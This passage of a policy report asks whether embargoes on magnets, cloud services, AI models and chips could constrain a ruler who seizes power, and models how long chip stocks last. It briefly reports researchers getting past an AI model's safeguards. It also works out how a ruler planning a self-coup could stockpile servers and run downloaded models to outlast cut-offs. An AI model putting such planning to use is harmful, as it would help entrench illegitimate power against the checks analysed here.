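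Exports recovered unevenly once officials began granting licences. China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*), while shipments to the United States stayed restricted. China shipped 512 tonnes there in August, 13 per cent less than the previous August and 20 per cent less than in July. One month's figure may reflect when customers placed their orders, but a lack of magnets does not easily explain the contrast with the world total.

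Prices outside China rose far above those inside. In the spring of 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. Global Rift, citing S&P's price data, reports that by the end of October dysprosium oxide sold for about $4,100 a kilogram in North America and terbium oxide for about $8,100.

The car plants closed because, for some weeks, manufacturers could not get enough magnets at any price. They would gladly have paid several times the usual price. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by just 0.1 per cent. A tariff can't stop production in this way, because the buyer can always pay it.

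China suspended the October controls before most of them took effect. The IEA estimates that, if fully applied, they would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. These figures count the whole value of products that contain rare earths, so they measure how much production is exposed rather than how much would be lost. Actual losses could be smaller, since a factory might lose only a month's output, redesign a part, or buy smuggled rare earths.

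### What Washington gave up

The clearest technological concession the United States made was on chip design software. It restricted sales of the software to China in May 2025, while rare-earth magnets were scarce, and lifted the restrictions in early July, after China had agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. But the restrictions were only weeks old, so lifting them just restored the access China had earlier that spring, and American officials may have imposed them partly as something to trade away.

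The November truce was a larger package. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States agreed to:

- remove 10 percentage points of the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid;
- keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold for another year;
- suspend fees and other measures aimed at Chinese shipping;
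- suspend the affiliates rule, which extended US export restrictions to companies affiliated with those on its blacklists.

China's promises went beyond rare earths. It would restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl, suspend its retaliatory tariffs, and buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028. It would also help restart exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch company whose simple chips are used in cars. Because the deal covered so many issues, nobody can match each American concession to a single Chinese threat.

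The case is strongest for the affiliates rule. The United States published it on 30 September 2025, and China announced its broader controls nine days later. Each side then suspended its own measure for a year. When the year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspended the American rule until 10 January 2027, the same date China chose for its rare-earth controls. The two governments evidently treated the measures as a pair.

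The tariff cuts are harder to attribute to the rare-earth controls. Washington tied the 10-point cut to China's promises on fentanyl, and tariffs were also costing American importers money. The courts intervened too. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, relays a Chinese government statement that one set of American tariffs had been ruled invalid and that Washington planned to replace it under another law. Some of China's tariff relief by late 2026 may therefore owe more to American court rulings than to the rare-earth controls.

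Washington kept its controls on the most advanced AI chips under the truce. It was still adding to them a year later, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). So the rare-earth controls stopped one new American restriction and probably discouraged others, but they did not undo the older restrictions that mattered most to China.

The controls also seem to have worked mainly by putting pressure on the American government through its supporters. Magnet shortages idled private car plants, whose owners and workers could complain to an elected president. There is no sign that the government itself came close to running out of anything it needed to govern. A ruler who no longer depended on carmakers or voters could have tolerated the closures for longer and directed the remaining magnets to the security forces.

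China used this leverage to seek relief from tariffs and technology controls. It has not tried to influence how Americans are governed, and the bargain did not cover the powers of Congress or the courts. An American ruler who had ignored an election could still offer China lower tariffs or better access to chips, perhaps more freely than a president who had to answer to Congress. China could then lift the embargo with the ruler still in office.

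### Japan in 2010 and again in 2026

China had used rare earths in a dispute before. In September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler after it collided with patrol boats near islands that both countries claim. Shipments of rare earths to Japan then stalled for about two months. China denied imposing an embargo, and it had already cut its export quota for all countries by about 40 per cent that July, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage was punishment.

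Japan released the captain on 24 September, within days of the first reports of blocked shipments and too soon for factories to have run out of rare earths. If rare earths influenced the decision, they did so through fear of a shortage. It is uncertain whether they did, because China had also detained four Japanese citizens and broken off high-level contacts. In 2025 China instead restricted exports openly, through a licensing system, which let it say what it was restricting and negotiate over when to stop.

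Japan spent money and a decade or more reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths, but did not end it. A government-backed loan and investment helped the Australian company Lynas build a supply chain outside China. Japanese manufacturers also learned to use less, and the IEA reports that government policies pursued with industry cut the country's total rare-earth demand to 30 per cent below its 2010 level. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to around 60 per cent.

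Japan had diversified more seriously than any other large buyer, but 15 years later China could still cut a large part of its supply. In January 2026 China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, after the Japanese prime minister suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could draw in Japan's forces. Magnet shipments were 52.2 per cent lower than a year earlier in July and 17.1 per cent lower in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Exports of rare-earth compounds fell by 48 per cent in August.

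### Mines, separation plants and magnet factories outside China

After 2010, high prices encouraged new mines, and then prices collapsed. Molycorp, which had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015. Any company that builds a plant during a shortage runs the same risk, because China can resume exports and undercut it.

The American government has tried to remove that risk for one company. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to take a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. MP is expanding its separation and magnet making. Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025, which hardly anyone outside China had been doing commercially, and Iluka is building a refinery in Western Australia.

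These efforts have begun to have an effect. According to the IEA, mineral refining generally became more concentrated in 2025, but rare-earth refining became less so, thanks to new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. The decline in concentration was modest. Bloomberg Intelligence, as quoted by Global Rift, expects output of neodymium and praseodymium outside China to grow about 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2030, but still projects a 36 per cent shortfall.

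Planned capacity outside China shrinks at each step from the mine to the magnet. According to the IEA, existing and announced projects there could mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035. They could refine less than 40,000 tonnes and turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metals, alloys and magnets. Without further investment, some of the new mines would have to send their output to China for processing, much as Mountain Pass used to.

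Separation and magnet making lag partly because the equipment is scarce. For example, grain boundary diffusion spreads dysprosium or terbium along the edges of a magnet's grains, where a small amount has the most effect. According to the IEA, only one company outside China supplies the equipment for this process, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese cost. Outside the dominant country, refineries for critical minerals in general cost 20 to 150 per cent more to build, sometimes even more, and about 50 per cent more to run.

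Gallium and germanium have a different bottleneck. Refiners recover them as by-products of other metals, so producers can't open a germanium mine when the price rises. Germanium comes largely from zinc processing, and many smelters outside China are struggling to stay open.

Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, expects the United States to rely on Chinese rare earths well into the 2030s. An American ruler who seized power in the next few years would therefore need China's consent, or another supplier's whole output, to build robots on a large scale for long. Stockpiling would be the cheapest way to get around this dependence. The IEA estimates that a reserve covering a year of exposed imports would have a net operating cost of about $200 million for all countries outside China combined. A government planning to offend its supplier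 could afford that many times over, but it would have to buy the magnets before the supplier objected.

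## Can a foreign cloud provider switch a government off?

A government can stockpile magnets before its supplier objects, but it cannot stockpile cloud computing, which means renting someone else's machines over the internet. When the provider closes an account, the customer's programs on those machines stop. The damage can follow within hours, compared with weeks for magnets. Cloud services are therefore one of the few foreign supplies whose loss could be felt during a military coup, while the plotters are still trying to convince the army that they have won.

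### What a government rents

| What the government rents | What it does | What happens if the provider withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Run the government's programs and store its files | Programs stop, and officials cannot reach files unless they have copies elsewhere |
| Office software | Handles email, documents and video calls | Officials lose messages and shared documents, but can start again on another service within days |
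| Identity and security services | Check who is logging in, hold encryption keys and watch for intruders | Officials may lose access to other companies' software too, and nobody can read files without the keys |
| AI models | Answer requests that the government's programs send over the internet | Answers stop at once, and programs have to switch to another model |

The provider can withdraw any of these within hours by changing settings in its own systems. Its home government cannot change the settings itself, but it can order the provider to do so through sanctions, which forbid companies to serve a named person or organisation, or through export controls.

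The country hosting a data centre can cut off the centre's power and network cables, or send in the police. These are clumsy ways to stop one customer, because only the provider knows which machines hold that customer's work, and the provider may keep a second copy of it in another country.

### Three withdrawals in 2025

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. American companies that serve a sanctioned person risk criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email, and Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

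heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court. Techzine adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while the account was being disconnected. Both reports could be true if Khan's mailbox was the only one disconnected. Neither makes clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected it.

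By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's officials. The prosecutor's office slowed down for some months because nobody was sure which kinds of help to a sanctioned colleague were illegal, but investigations continued. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole court. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told JusticeInfo that such sanctions would halt the court's work.

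The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13 per cent owned by the Russian company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services because of the sanctions, although neither India nor the United States had imposed them. Nayara turned to the Indian firm Rediff for a substitute, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), and asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to resume service. It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European rules, S&P Global reports.

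The court issued notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored access on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025), so the court did not have to decide whether the suspension was lawful. Microsoft has a large business in India and probably did not want an Indian judge to rule on that question. Nayara cut output at its refinery that month because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, problems that did much more harm than the loss of email.

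Only one of the three cases involved a state's security forces, and in that case Microsoft acted without an order from any government. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. The unit had reportedly concluded that its own infrastructure could not hold a whole population's calls (Berger 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*).

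On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by the Israeli Defence Ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of a news report and that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Unit 8200 had seven weeks' warning. It appears to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, according to the *Guardian* story in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. A transfer of that size is feasible. If the unit had a connection of 100 gigabits a second (an invented figure), it would take

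8 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds,

or a little over a week. Israeli military officials told reporters that the cut-off did no operational damage, though they might have said so in any case.

CBS News cited intelligence sources as saying that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. A provider that acts alone may therefore just send its customer to a rival. Unit 8200 would have been denied the storage only if all the large cloud companies had refused to provide it and Microsoft had acted before the unit copied its data.

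### Nineteen days without two AI models

Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Customers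 whose requests went to a data centre in Europe also lost access.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. It has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking tools to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

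The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, sooner than courts usually settle such questions.

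Foreign users had access to Fable 5 for three days, then lost it for 19, until 1 July. They kept all of Anthropic's other models and could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, considers comparable in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Shamir expected little economic harm in the short run. European governments had built cloud services deeply into their administration but had not yet done the same with American AI models.

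Fewer organisations lost Mythos 5, but they had more trouble replacing it and waited longer to get it back. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore it to a group of American organisations, which remained the only ones with access for some time after the controls ended, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer version 5.1. It already had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

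Accounts differ on what ENISA lost in June. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that had access and lost it. But early that month an ENISA source told Agence Europe that the agency's access was not yet confirmed. ENISA probably lost the prospect of access and some months of testing. Its own negotiations with Anthropic over terms caused part of that delay.

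Close allies did no better. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Because of the order, even some analysts at the American National Security Agency could no longer use the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

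The department acted because researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. No foreign government had provoked the order. The order shows that Washington can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening, but it is weak evidence that Washington would do so in response to a coup.

A cut-off aimed at a ruler would probably look more like Microsoft's action against Unit 8200. Microsoft knew which accounts belonged to the Israeli Defence Ministry and could disable some and leave the rest. If the customer were a whole government, the provider would have to separate the secret police from the hospitals, and a ruler could make that harder by putting both on the same account.

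### Where the machines are and who owns them

The research institute Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had about a tenth. The estimate is 18 months old and covers only clusters that researchers could identify, but a Carnegie Endowment report still used the May 2025 figure in June 2026.

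American companies also own much of the capacity abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The total American share is higher, because that figure leaves out other American owners such as xAI. An American company's data centre in Ireland counts as Irish by location, but its American ownership matters more when the US government gives an order.

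A Chinese leader has little to fear from being cut off by a foreign cloud provider, because China has its own cloud companies and AI models. Its data centres are smaller, though. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

States that rent most of their computing are the most exposed, and many of them rent it from American companies. An American ruler could answer a foreign embargo on chipmaking parts by threatening to cut off the embargoing country's access to email and AI models. Foreign cloud companies supply too little of the US government's computing to threaten much in return.

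The providers that could cut off an American ruler are American companies, so they would be a domestic check. The government has already put pressure on companies that set conditions on how it uses their technology. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that set such limits.

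### What a host country could do

If every country except the United States and China seized all the AI clusters on its soil, together they would hold about a tenth of the world's capacity, based on 2025 figures, and an American ruler could govern without that share.

The host would also gain only the building, the chips and perhaps some local staff, without the software the provider uses to run its network or the keys to other customers' encrypted files. The provider could lock the machines from abroad. The host's engineers could probably wipe servers with Nvidia chips and install other software within weeks or months, because many organisations run such servers without a cloud provider. Chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres would be harder to reuse.

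A ruler whose ministries use an American-owned data centre in the capital has the same problem, because the provider can disable their accounts from its head office even if police guard the building. Cutting the data centre's connection to the outside world would block the provider's command, but would probably also stop many of the services the ministries were trying to protect.

Hosting may be more useful as a bargaining chip. Shamir points out that AI companies are short of computing capacity. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent some from its direct competitor xAI. If American companies needed European data centres, they would lose more by cutting Europe off. A reader replying to Shamir objected that the June directive worked because Anthropic obeys the American government, and that it would have to obey wherever its machines were. The American government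 could indeed still order a cutoff, but hosting would give American companies a reason to lobby against one, and Washington has changed its export rules under such pressure before.

Providers have also promised to resist. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would contest in court any government order to halt its European cloud operations, and would arrange for services to continue if it lost (Chan 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*). A lawsuit protects the customer only if a judge suspends the order before the provider has to obey it. Anthropic disagreed publicly with the June directive but complied the same day.

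### Sovereign clouds

After the June cut-off, politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called for more control over the AI their countries rely on, according to Tom's Hardware. Many governments were already paying for "sovereign clouds", meant to keep working whatever a foreign government decides. Some of these only keep the data inside the country, on an American company's machines. In others, a local company runs American software under licence and will eventually need updates from the software's maker. A local company that owns its machines and uses freely available software cannot be shut off remotely, although it still has to import its chips.

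Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* points out that Canada has committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, yet American cloud companies, which must obey American law, operate key facilities. The International Criminal Court went further, confirming in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with OpenDesk, free software from a company owned by the German state. But its prosecutors were still using other Microsoft products months later.

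The European Union is putting more money into European technology through its Tech Sovereignty Package, but it has scaled down its plans for large AI data centres and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud and AI development. Security agencies are moving faster. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June 2026 that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also switched, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Fund expects Europe to move national security data onto its own systems over time while commercial users stay on American ones.

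That order of priorities makes sense for a democracy worried about foreign coercion. It would also weaken the foreign check on any later ruler, because the police and intelligence services would be the first to stop depending on foreign providers. A cut-off would then fall mainly on businesses and their customers, so it would put pressure on the ruler through supporters, and that kind of pressure matters less as a ruler automates.

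International agreements can also end up protecting people who seize power. In February 2025, France and the United Arab Emirates agreed to plan "data embassies", servers in one country that hold the other's data under special legal protection. That protection would cover whoever governs the state that owns the data, including someone who had seized power, unless the agreement let the host suspend it after a coup.

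### Models that nobody can recall

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on machines they control, and customers only send requests and receive answers. Other developers, notably in China, publish their models' weights. Once a government is running one of these open-weight models on its own machines, the developer cannot withdraw it, and a US government order would not stop it from working.

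Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. The German Marshall Fund says Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration of a software attack that helped prompt the June directive.

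A downloaded model still needs hardware. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A Blackwell accelerator has about 190, so six could hold the model, and a standard server with eight would leave room for the requests being processed. A ministry could probably draft documents and search its records with a handful of these servers. The Unit 8200 programme was reportedly designed to analyse millions of phone calls a day, which would take many more servers.

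A ruler who rents every machine therefore gains little from downloading a model, unless another provider will run it. But a state can easily afford a few hundred servers, and a leader planning a self-coup could buy them years in advance. Suppliers could then withhold only additional machines and newer models. Relying on an ageing model would seriously weaken the state's network defences against hackers with better models, but it would matter much less for censoring messages or sorting police files.

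## How long can a ruler run on stock already in hand?

A chip embargo stops new supply but doesn't shut down installed machines. An accelerator in a ruler's own data centre will keep working as long as it has electricity, cooling and occasional repairs, so whether the embargo restrains the ruler depends on when it begins.

Stock is what a country already has installed or stored, and flow is what it must keep receiving. Chips are mostly stock, while cloud computing is all flow.

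### A simple model

Suppose a ruler has *S*₀ machines when the embargo starts and needs at least *R* of them. A fraction *d* of the machines fails for good each year. (In the first section *d* stood for a delay; here it is a rate of loss.) The ruler can still add *P* machines a year from sources that the embargo cannot reach, such as domestic factories. The stock then changes each year by *P* − *dS*, and after *t* years it is

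*S*(*t*) = *P*/*d* + (*S*₀ − *P*/*d*)e^(−*dt*).

Over time the stock approaches *P*/*d*, the level at which new machines just make up for failures. If a ruler starts with enough machines and *R* is no higher than *P*/*d*, the embargo never bites. Otherwise it bites after

*t* = (1/*d*) ln[(*S*₀ − *P*/*d*) / (*R* − *P*/*d*)] years.

The model is only illustrative. It treats all machines as alike and assumes that they fail at a steady rate.

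A ruler who has 100 machines, needs 20, makes none and loses 10 per cent a year will run short ln(100/20)/0.10, or about 16 years, after the embargo begins, which is too late to affect almost any power grab. If the same ruler can make three machines a year, the stock never falls below 3/0.10 = 30, so the embargo never causes a shortage. But a ruler who starts with 100 machines, needs 50, makes none and loses 25 per cent a year runs short after ln(100/50)/0.25, or about 2.8 years, which could matter during a self-coup that takes five years.

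Better software can reduce the number of machines a ruler needs. Suppose the need shrinks at a rate *g*, from *R*₀ to *R*₀e^(−*gt*). If *g* is at least as large as *d*, then

*S*(*t*) ≥ *S*₀e^(−*dt*) ≥ *R*₀e^(−*dt*) ≥ *R*₀e^(−*gt*),

so a stock that suffices at the start always suffices, even with no new machines at all.

Fortune (2025) cites analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro who say that software can make Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, two to three times faster than at launch. Spread over five years, that is a *g* of about 0.14 to 0.22. In the last example, it would delay the shortage from 2.8 years to between 6 and 23 years. Rulers could not count on this, though, because Nvidia writes much of the software and could stop supplying updates, and because the easiest software improvements tend to come early.

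### How often accelerators fail for good

The failure rate that people quote most often is 9 per cent a year, which SpaceDaily attributes to a Meta study of its Llama model. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, explains where the number comes from. (A GPU is the kind of accelerator that Nvidia makes.) Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the generation before Blackwell, and had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. It put 148 of them down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, so the yearly rate was

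(148 + 72)/16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 0.09.

But Meta was counting interruptions, and an interruption often leaves the hardware usable. For example, an H100 can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare when it restarts. Estimates of the share of failures that a restart can fix vary widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7 per cent in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

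Operators replace far fewer chips than the 9 per cent figure suggests. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days on Delta, a research computer in Illinois. According to Zeoli, Delta's operators replaced six GPUs in those periods, which comes to 0.36 per cent of the A100s a year and 0.82 per cent of the H100s. The H100 figure rests on only two replacements, so the true rate could easily be from about 0.1 to 3 per cent. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time, and harder use might wear them out faster.

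Summit, a larger American machine, provides similar evidence. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) found that memory errors too severe for the chip to correct affected 112 of Summit's 27,756 GPUs, or 0.4 per cent, between January 2020 and May 2022. These errors did not become more frequent as the machine aged. GPUs can also fail in other ways, so 0.4 per cent is a minimum.

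Summit's predecessor, Titan, did much worse. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among 19,319 of Titan's older GPUs. The rate was roughly 4 per cent a year over Titan's nearly seven-year life, but many of the failures came at around three and a half years. Failing resistors on the circuit boards were a common cause. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the GPUs needed three rounds of rework. If a ruler's chips shared a faulty part, many could fail within a year or two, and under an embargo the ruler could not send them back to the maker.

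The highest published rate of hardware failure is IBM's, which *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites as 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI systems. The vendor had to repair many of these failures, and the rate includes faults that a new part would fix. If nobody could fix them, the stock would shrink by roughly a fifth to almost a half every year.

The table puts these rates into the model, for a ruler who gets no new machines.

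| Evidence | Loss rate *d* per year | Years until half the machines are left | Years until a fifth are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s replaced on Delta, according to Zeoli | 0.008 | 85 | 196 |
| Older GPUs on Titan, from Min and colleagues | 0.04 | 17 | 40 |
| Meta's interruptions, if every one had killed a GPU | 0.09 | 8 | 18 |
| IBM's lower rate in *ReviveMoE*, with no repairs | 0.24 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
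| IBM's higher rate in *ReviveMoE*, with no repairs | 0.62 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The 85-year figure is not credible, because Delta's records cover only the H100s' first months and electronics eventually age. But for a ruler who can still carry out repairs, the most realistic failure rates are probably in the low single digits of percent per year, which would leave most of the machines working for a decade.

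### Why companies retire chips that still work

The press has reported much shorter lifetimes. Shilov, in Tom's Hardware, reported an estimate of one to three years from an unnamed architect at Google. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim to an anonymous investor's Twitter post, which quoted what looks like a paid interview. Goedecke cites, as evidence against it, a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. The cloud company CoreWeave has since rented out A100s under contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

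Many estimates of a chip's life measure how long it is profitable to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a chip stops being worth running when its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. This happens sooner when newer chips do the same work with less power. An embargo keeps the newer chips out, so a ruler would have good reason to run the old ones until they broke. The higher power bill would be a minor expense for a government trying to stay in office.

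### Repairs and spare parts

The IBM rows in the table show how much longer a stock of machines lasts when they can be repaired. Suppose 2 per cent of the hardware fails each month, but technicians can fix three-quarters of the faults with parts from other broken machines. The yearly loss rate then falls from 0.24 to 0.06, and the time until half the machines are left rises from under three years to more than eleven.

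A repair trade can grow under an embargo, as it has in China. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that around a dozen small companies fix Nvidia accelerators, mainly H100s, which the United States had banned from sale in China before their launch. One company handles up to 500 chips a month, and another charges about 10 per cent of the original price, according to The Decoder. At a failure rate of 4 per cent a year, a workshop that fixed 500 chips a month could maintain a stock of 150,000, provided it could repair every fault and find the parts.

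Parts would be the harder problem. Fans and power supplies are available from many countries, but a replacement for a dead memory stack can only come from another accelerator or from one of the three companies that make memory stacks. Smaller countries might also lack technicians. A state that has always relied on its supplier's engineers would begin the embargo with a loss rate nearer to IBM's and have to bring it down quickly.

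### Stockpiles and smuggling

A ruler who expects an embargo can buy extra chips while they are still for sale. In the model with no new supply, doubling the stock adds (ln 2)/*d* years, where *d* is the annual loss rate. This is almost seven years at a loss rate of 10 per cent and just under three at 25 per cent, so stockpiling helps most where machines already last well. Stockpiling chips is expensive compared with storing magnets, but the ruler can use the extra chips immediately.

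Companies that sell servers keep much smaller reserves. In March 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a notice telling clients that the Chinese server maker H3C had almost run out of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. H3C denied issuing the notice. If the notice was accurate, a break in supply would within weeks have stopped H3C's customers from expanding, though the H20s they had already installed would have kept running.

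*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to limit AI, treats chip factories as a bigger concern than chip sales because chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. In the model, a factory raises *P* and a sale raises only *S*₀. The failure records suggest that the proposal understates how long chips physically last, but they also make a small *P* matter more. At a loss rate of 1 per cent a year, a ruler who has 100,000 accelerators and needs 20,000 could keep that many running indefinitely by adding 200 a year. Smugglers could probably supply 200, since H100s have reached Shenzhen's repair shops despite a ban.

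A slight leak can therefore completely defeat an embargo meant to run down a small, essential stock, but it hardly matters if the embargo is meant to stop a ruler from building data centres with hundreds of thousands of new chips.

### Which inputs run out first

How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on whether the ruler has prepared for it. The table ranks five inputs by how soon a prepared ruler would feel the loss. The times are rough estimates. Those for cloud services and magnets are the firmest, because supplies of both have been cut off before.

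| Input | Ruler who has not prepared | Ruler who has stored what can be stored | What stops first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | Hours | Hours, for anything without a working copy elsewhere | Programs on rented machines |
| Chemicals and gases for chipmaking | Weeks to months | Six months to a year for most photoresists; longer for some gases | Chip factories |
| Service of chipmaking machines | Months | Perhaps one to several years, using stored parts and spare machines | Chip factories, starting with EUV |
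| Magnets | Weeks | As long as the reserve lasts, which could be years | Production of robots, drones and missiles |
| New chips | Expansion stops within weeks or months | Often a decade or more before installed machines fall short | Growth in computing |

Magnets rank fourth here because they keep well and a government needs comparatively few of them. They would come second in a ranking for unprepared buyers, because carmakers ran short within weeks in 2025.

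Withholding chemicals or service harms a ruler's data centres only by stopping domestic chip production. In the model, the stock begins its slow decline towards zero only after the factories close and *P* falls to zero. A photoresist embargo would have no effect on a state with no advanced chip factory.

### Policing, training and keeping up with rivals

How many accelerators a ruler needs depends on their use, and domestic surveillance needs the fewest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone to one another, which makes 250 million minutes of conversation. If one accelerator can transcribe speech 100 times faster than people talk, it can process 144,000 minutes of calls a day, so about 1,700 accelerators could transcribe every call. Searching the transcripts with a language model would take more. But a government that owned 20,000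 accelerators and lost a quarter of them every year without replacing any could still transcribe every call for more than eight years.

Old chips also suit this work. Alpine Macro's analysts note that the latest hardware is often not essential for running a model, as opposed to training one. Enforcement by robots and drones is more vulnerable to a supply cutoff, because the machines crash, break and wear out their motors, and building replacements takes magnets as well as chips.

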